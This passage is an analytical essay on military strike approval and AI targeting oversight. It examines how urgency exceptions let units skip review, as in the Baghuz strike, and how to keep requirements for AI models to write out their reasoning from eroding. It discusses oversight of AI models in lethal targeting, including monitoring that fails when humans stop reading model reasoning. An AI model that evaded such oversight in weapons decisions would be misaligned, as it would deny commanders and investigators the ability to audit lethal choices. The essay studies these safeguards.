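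The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), by the retired Air Force strike controller Wes Bryant, disputes the second report. Approval for a deliberate strike can take hours, days or weeks, which is too long for troops under attack. Bryant argues that gun trucks driving towards friendly forces are a threat even when they are miles away, so distance from the fighting proves little. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that several current and former senior special operations officers also denied a widespread pattern of carelessness about civilians.

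The 80% figure does not settle the dispute, because Allied troops were on the offensive for much of this period and many of the strikes may have been truly urgent. To find out how many were not, an investigator would have to check which targets could have waited.

The military has published a review of only one of these strikes, in which an American jet dropped three bombs on a crowded camp near the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. The task force logged the strike as self-defence. The official column combines U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022) with casualty figures that the Pentagon gave to reporters, as listed in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*.

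| | The New York Times | Official account |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Drone video showed two or three armed men who did not appear to be fighting | Islamic State had counterattacked, and allied Syrian forces had asked for air support |
| The dead | About 70, by the first assessment | 52 fighters and 4 civilians |
| What the commander could see | A low-quality drone picture, while a better drone was overhead | Repeated confirmation that no civilians were in the area |
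| Afterwards | Officials delayed and concealed the facts | Staff missed deadlines but had no wish to conceal anything |

The official review found that the commander had broken neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. It did not examine how often the task force claimed self-defence.

The next two bombs fell five minutes after the first, which would have left enough time for 20 seconds of written reasoning. But a model would have needed the video from the better drone, and according to US Central Command, the task force did not know that drone was there.

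### How an exception becomes the usual route

The Times' account suggests that an exception for urgent cases can become routine, without anyone acting in bad faith, if the people whose time it saves also decide what is urgent and nobody else tracks how often they use it. Claiming urgency gets a unit its strike sooner, whereas a unit that waits may lose the target and gets little credit for waiting.

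Records alone do not stop an emergency route from becoming the normal one. The task force's log gave self-defence as the reason for the Baghuz strike, so somebody could have counted such entries. But the Times does not describe any share of self-defence strikes that would have triggered a review. Individual CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about roughly ten strikes, and a former task force officer said the resulting report found them all legal. Investigators in such an inquiry can judge each strike without asking why the emergency route was used so routinely.

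Gradual change is also hard to notice. Suppose a unit uses an exception for 10% of its decisions, and a supervisor objects only if the share grows by more than a tenth from one month to the next. If the share grows by exactly a tenth every month, it passes 80% after 22 months without an objection. A supervisor who compared each month with the original 10% would notice within the first year, when the share passed 20%.

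A targeting system with an "urgent" button that skips the written reasoning would recreate these conditions. Even if the designers expected crews to press it only for missile launchers, crews would have little reason not to press it for buildings too after a few weeks in which the fast answers looked as good as the slow ones. A default can have the same effect, as when Patriot crews relied on largely automatic operation in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

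### Two slow checks that lasted

Collateral damage estimation has lasted better. Before a planned strike, US staff estimate the risk to nearby civilians based on the weapon, the target and the surrounding buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set the method, which Bryant says strike cells regard as a "bible".

The method probably lasts because later steps depend on its result. A higher estimate generally means that a more senior officer must approve the strike, so staff who skip the estimate do not know whose approval they need. The estimate is also useful to staff because they can lower it by changing the plan, for example by choosing a smaller bomb. Estimating has support from outside the unit too, because the law of war requires feasible precautions and military lawyers review the strikes.

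A faster route may also have helped the check survive. If troops under fire had been required to complete the full process every time, commanders would have pressed to weaken it. Bryant says that every strike, including those in self-defence, must meet the same criteria, whereas the Times says self-defence let troops sidestep the lawyers and analysts. If the Times is right, the check survived for planned strikes, but one task force used the self-defence route for most of its strikes, and a buyer who looked only at the written method would not have known.

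Two-person control of nuclear weapons has no such workaround. To launch an American land-based missile, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. One officer therefore cannot bypass the rule, however urgent the launch seems. The second officer also adds only seconds, and crews have never launched a missile in war, so a shortcut would not lighten their daily work.

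A buyer can copy some of this. Software can hold back a recommendation until the model has finished its chain of reasoning, much as the second switch blocks a launch. It can also take an input for the next step from the text, such as the date of the newest image, so that the process stops if the chain is empty. But software can't make an officer think about what the text says, and requiring the officer to click "read" before approving would produce only weak evidence of it.

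### American policy in 2026

According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a law imposes it. In a speech reported by Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

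The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A new model's written reasoning can be less informative than its predecessor's, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer would have to repeat the monitorability tests within those 30 days.

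The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to a March report by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The update was due in early September and may have changed the provisions described here.

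The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. AI in those weapons must also follow the department's ethical principles, including traceability, which says that the relevant staff should understand how a system works and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A supplier could probably comply by providing design documents, test records and logs, none of which have to include a model's reasoning about a particular target.

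The directive does not require a model to write out its reasoning, and as far as public accounts show, the January strategy and the June memorandum do not either. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to a language model that drafts target lists. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

The directive also has an exception for urgency. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need. Unlike with the strike cell's exception, the person who decides is far from the battlefield and gains little from saying yes. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to report these waivers. It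 does not require written reasoning either, but it lets people outside the Pentagon count the waivers.

A reasoning requirement in a contract or a directive would have weaker protection. Because no law imposes it, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it if someone complained that it slowed delivery. Only Congress could prevent the board from doing so. So far, some members of Congress have focused on testing and human judgment. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a hasty revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

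### Reasons to keep the requirement and reasons to let it lapse

The strongest practical reason to keep written reasoning is that it helps people find faults. If a model recommends three bad targets in a week and the text shows that it relied on old images each time, engineers know where to start looking for the problem. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators come to distrust and then bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. So even a commander who cares only about speed has some reason to want the text.

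A written record can also protect a commander in court. The Baghuz review judged the commander on what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A dated record of the model's output would help establish what that information was. But it could also show that the output mentioned children and the officer approved the strike anyway. Officers will want to keep the text if they expect it to help them, but they have a reason to use the fast route if they fear it.

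Investigators have the clearest interest in written reasoning. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the lead F-15 pilot forgot to switch on the cockpit tape, so investigators had only the pilots' testimony for some questions. A week later, facing possible charges, the pilots gave explanations that differed significantly from their first ones. After the 2019 Baghuz strike, an evaluator in the inspector general's office could not find the video from the drone that the task force had used. The task force had also carried out the only immediate assessment of its own strike. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memo that the original review had accepted information gaps that prevented a complete assessment. A system can store a model's reasoning automatically and outside the unit's control, although the reasoning may leave out what mattered most and would not fill such gaps by itself.

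Written reasoning delays the crew, while the engineer, lawyer or investigator benefits from it months later. Reading it is also tedious when most of the text is sound. Suppose one recommendation in 200 has a fault that a reader could spot, and each chain of reasoning takes six minutes to read. An officer would then read for an average of 20 hours to find one fault. At two hours a day, that is one fault every ten days, and most officers would start skimming.

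Rules that take time also face outside pressure, since suppliers compete on speed and cost and the Pentagon's own strategy treats delay as a danger. An enemy with faster software adds to that pressure, even where a 20-second delay would make little difference.

In the two American cases, people dropped or bypassed steps that took their own time and attention. That suggests officers are more likely to drop the reading of a model's reasoning than the writing, which takes no human effort once the software is set up. A requirement to write out reasoning could therefore remain in force for years, with every chain complete and stored, after officers had stopped reading them.

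### Keeping exceptions rare

The cases suggest that the people in a hurry should not decide what counts as urgent. Air defence software already estimates how long a crew has before a threat arrives, and targeting staff can often estimate when a launcher will move. Software could allow the fast route only when the time available is shorter than the time needed to write and check the reasoning. An officer could still override the software in an emergency its designers had not foreseen, but the system would record the override separately.

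A count of fast-route decisions needs a fixed baseline and a consequence for exceeding it. Suppose tests suggest that 10% of decisions are truly urgent. Someone outside the unit could review any batch of 50 decisions in which crews used the fast route ten or more times. If the true rate stayed at 10% and the cases were independent, chance alone would trigger a review in about one batch in 40. At the 80% rate that the Times reported, nearly every batch would trigger one. Because emergencies cluster during an offensive, reaching the threshold should prompt questions rather than automatically close the fast route.

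Exceptions should also expire. A commander facing a missile raid might switch off the reasoning requirement for 12 hours. The software would then restore it unless an officer outside the unit renewed the exception and gave a reason. Renewals can also become routine, so they should be included in the count. The 1994 case also shows that everyone affected has to know about an exception while it lasts. A headquarters that receives a recommendation made without written reasoning should be able to see that at once.

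When there is no time for written reasoning before an action, the system can require it afterwards. A model could write its account within minutes, and the officer who chose the fast route could explain why the decision could not wait. The model's later account is weaker evidence of how it reached the decision than reasoning written beforehand. If writing the officer's explanation takes about as long as reading the original reasoning would have, officers save no work by choosing the fast route and have less reason to do so unless the deadline is real.

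An independent reviewer then has to read a share of these accounts. If a command made 200 exceptions a week and the reviewer read a random tenth at six minutes each, the work would take two hours. The reviewer should choose the sample, because a unit would be unlikely to send its worst cases. The reviewer could also check a few ordinary decisions each week by asking the approving officer what was in the model's reasoning.
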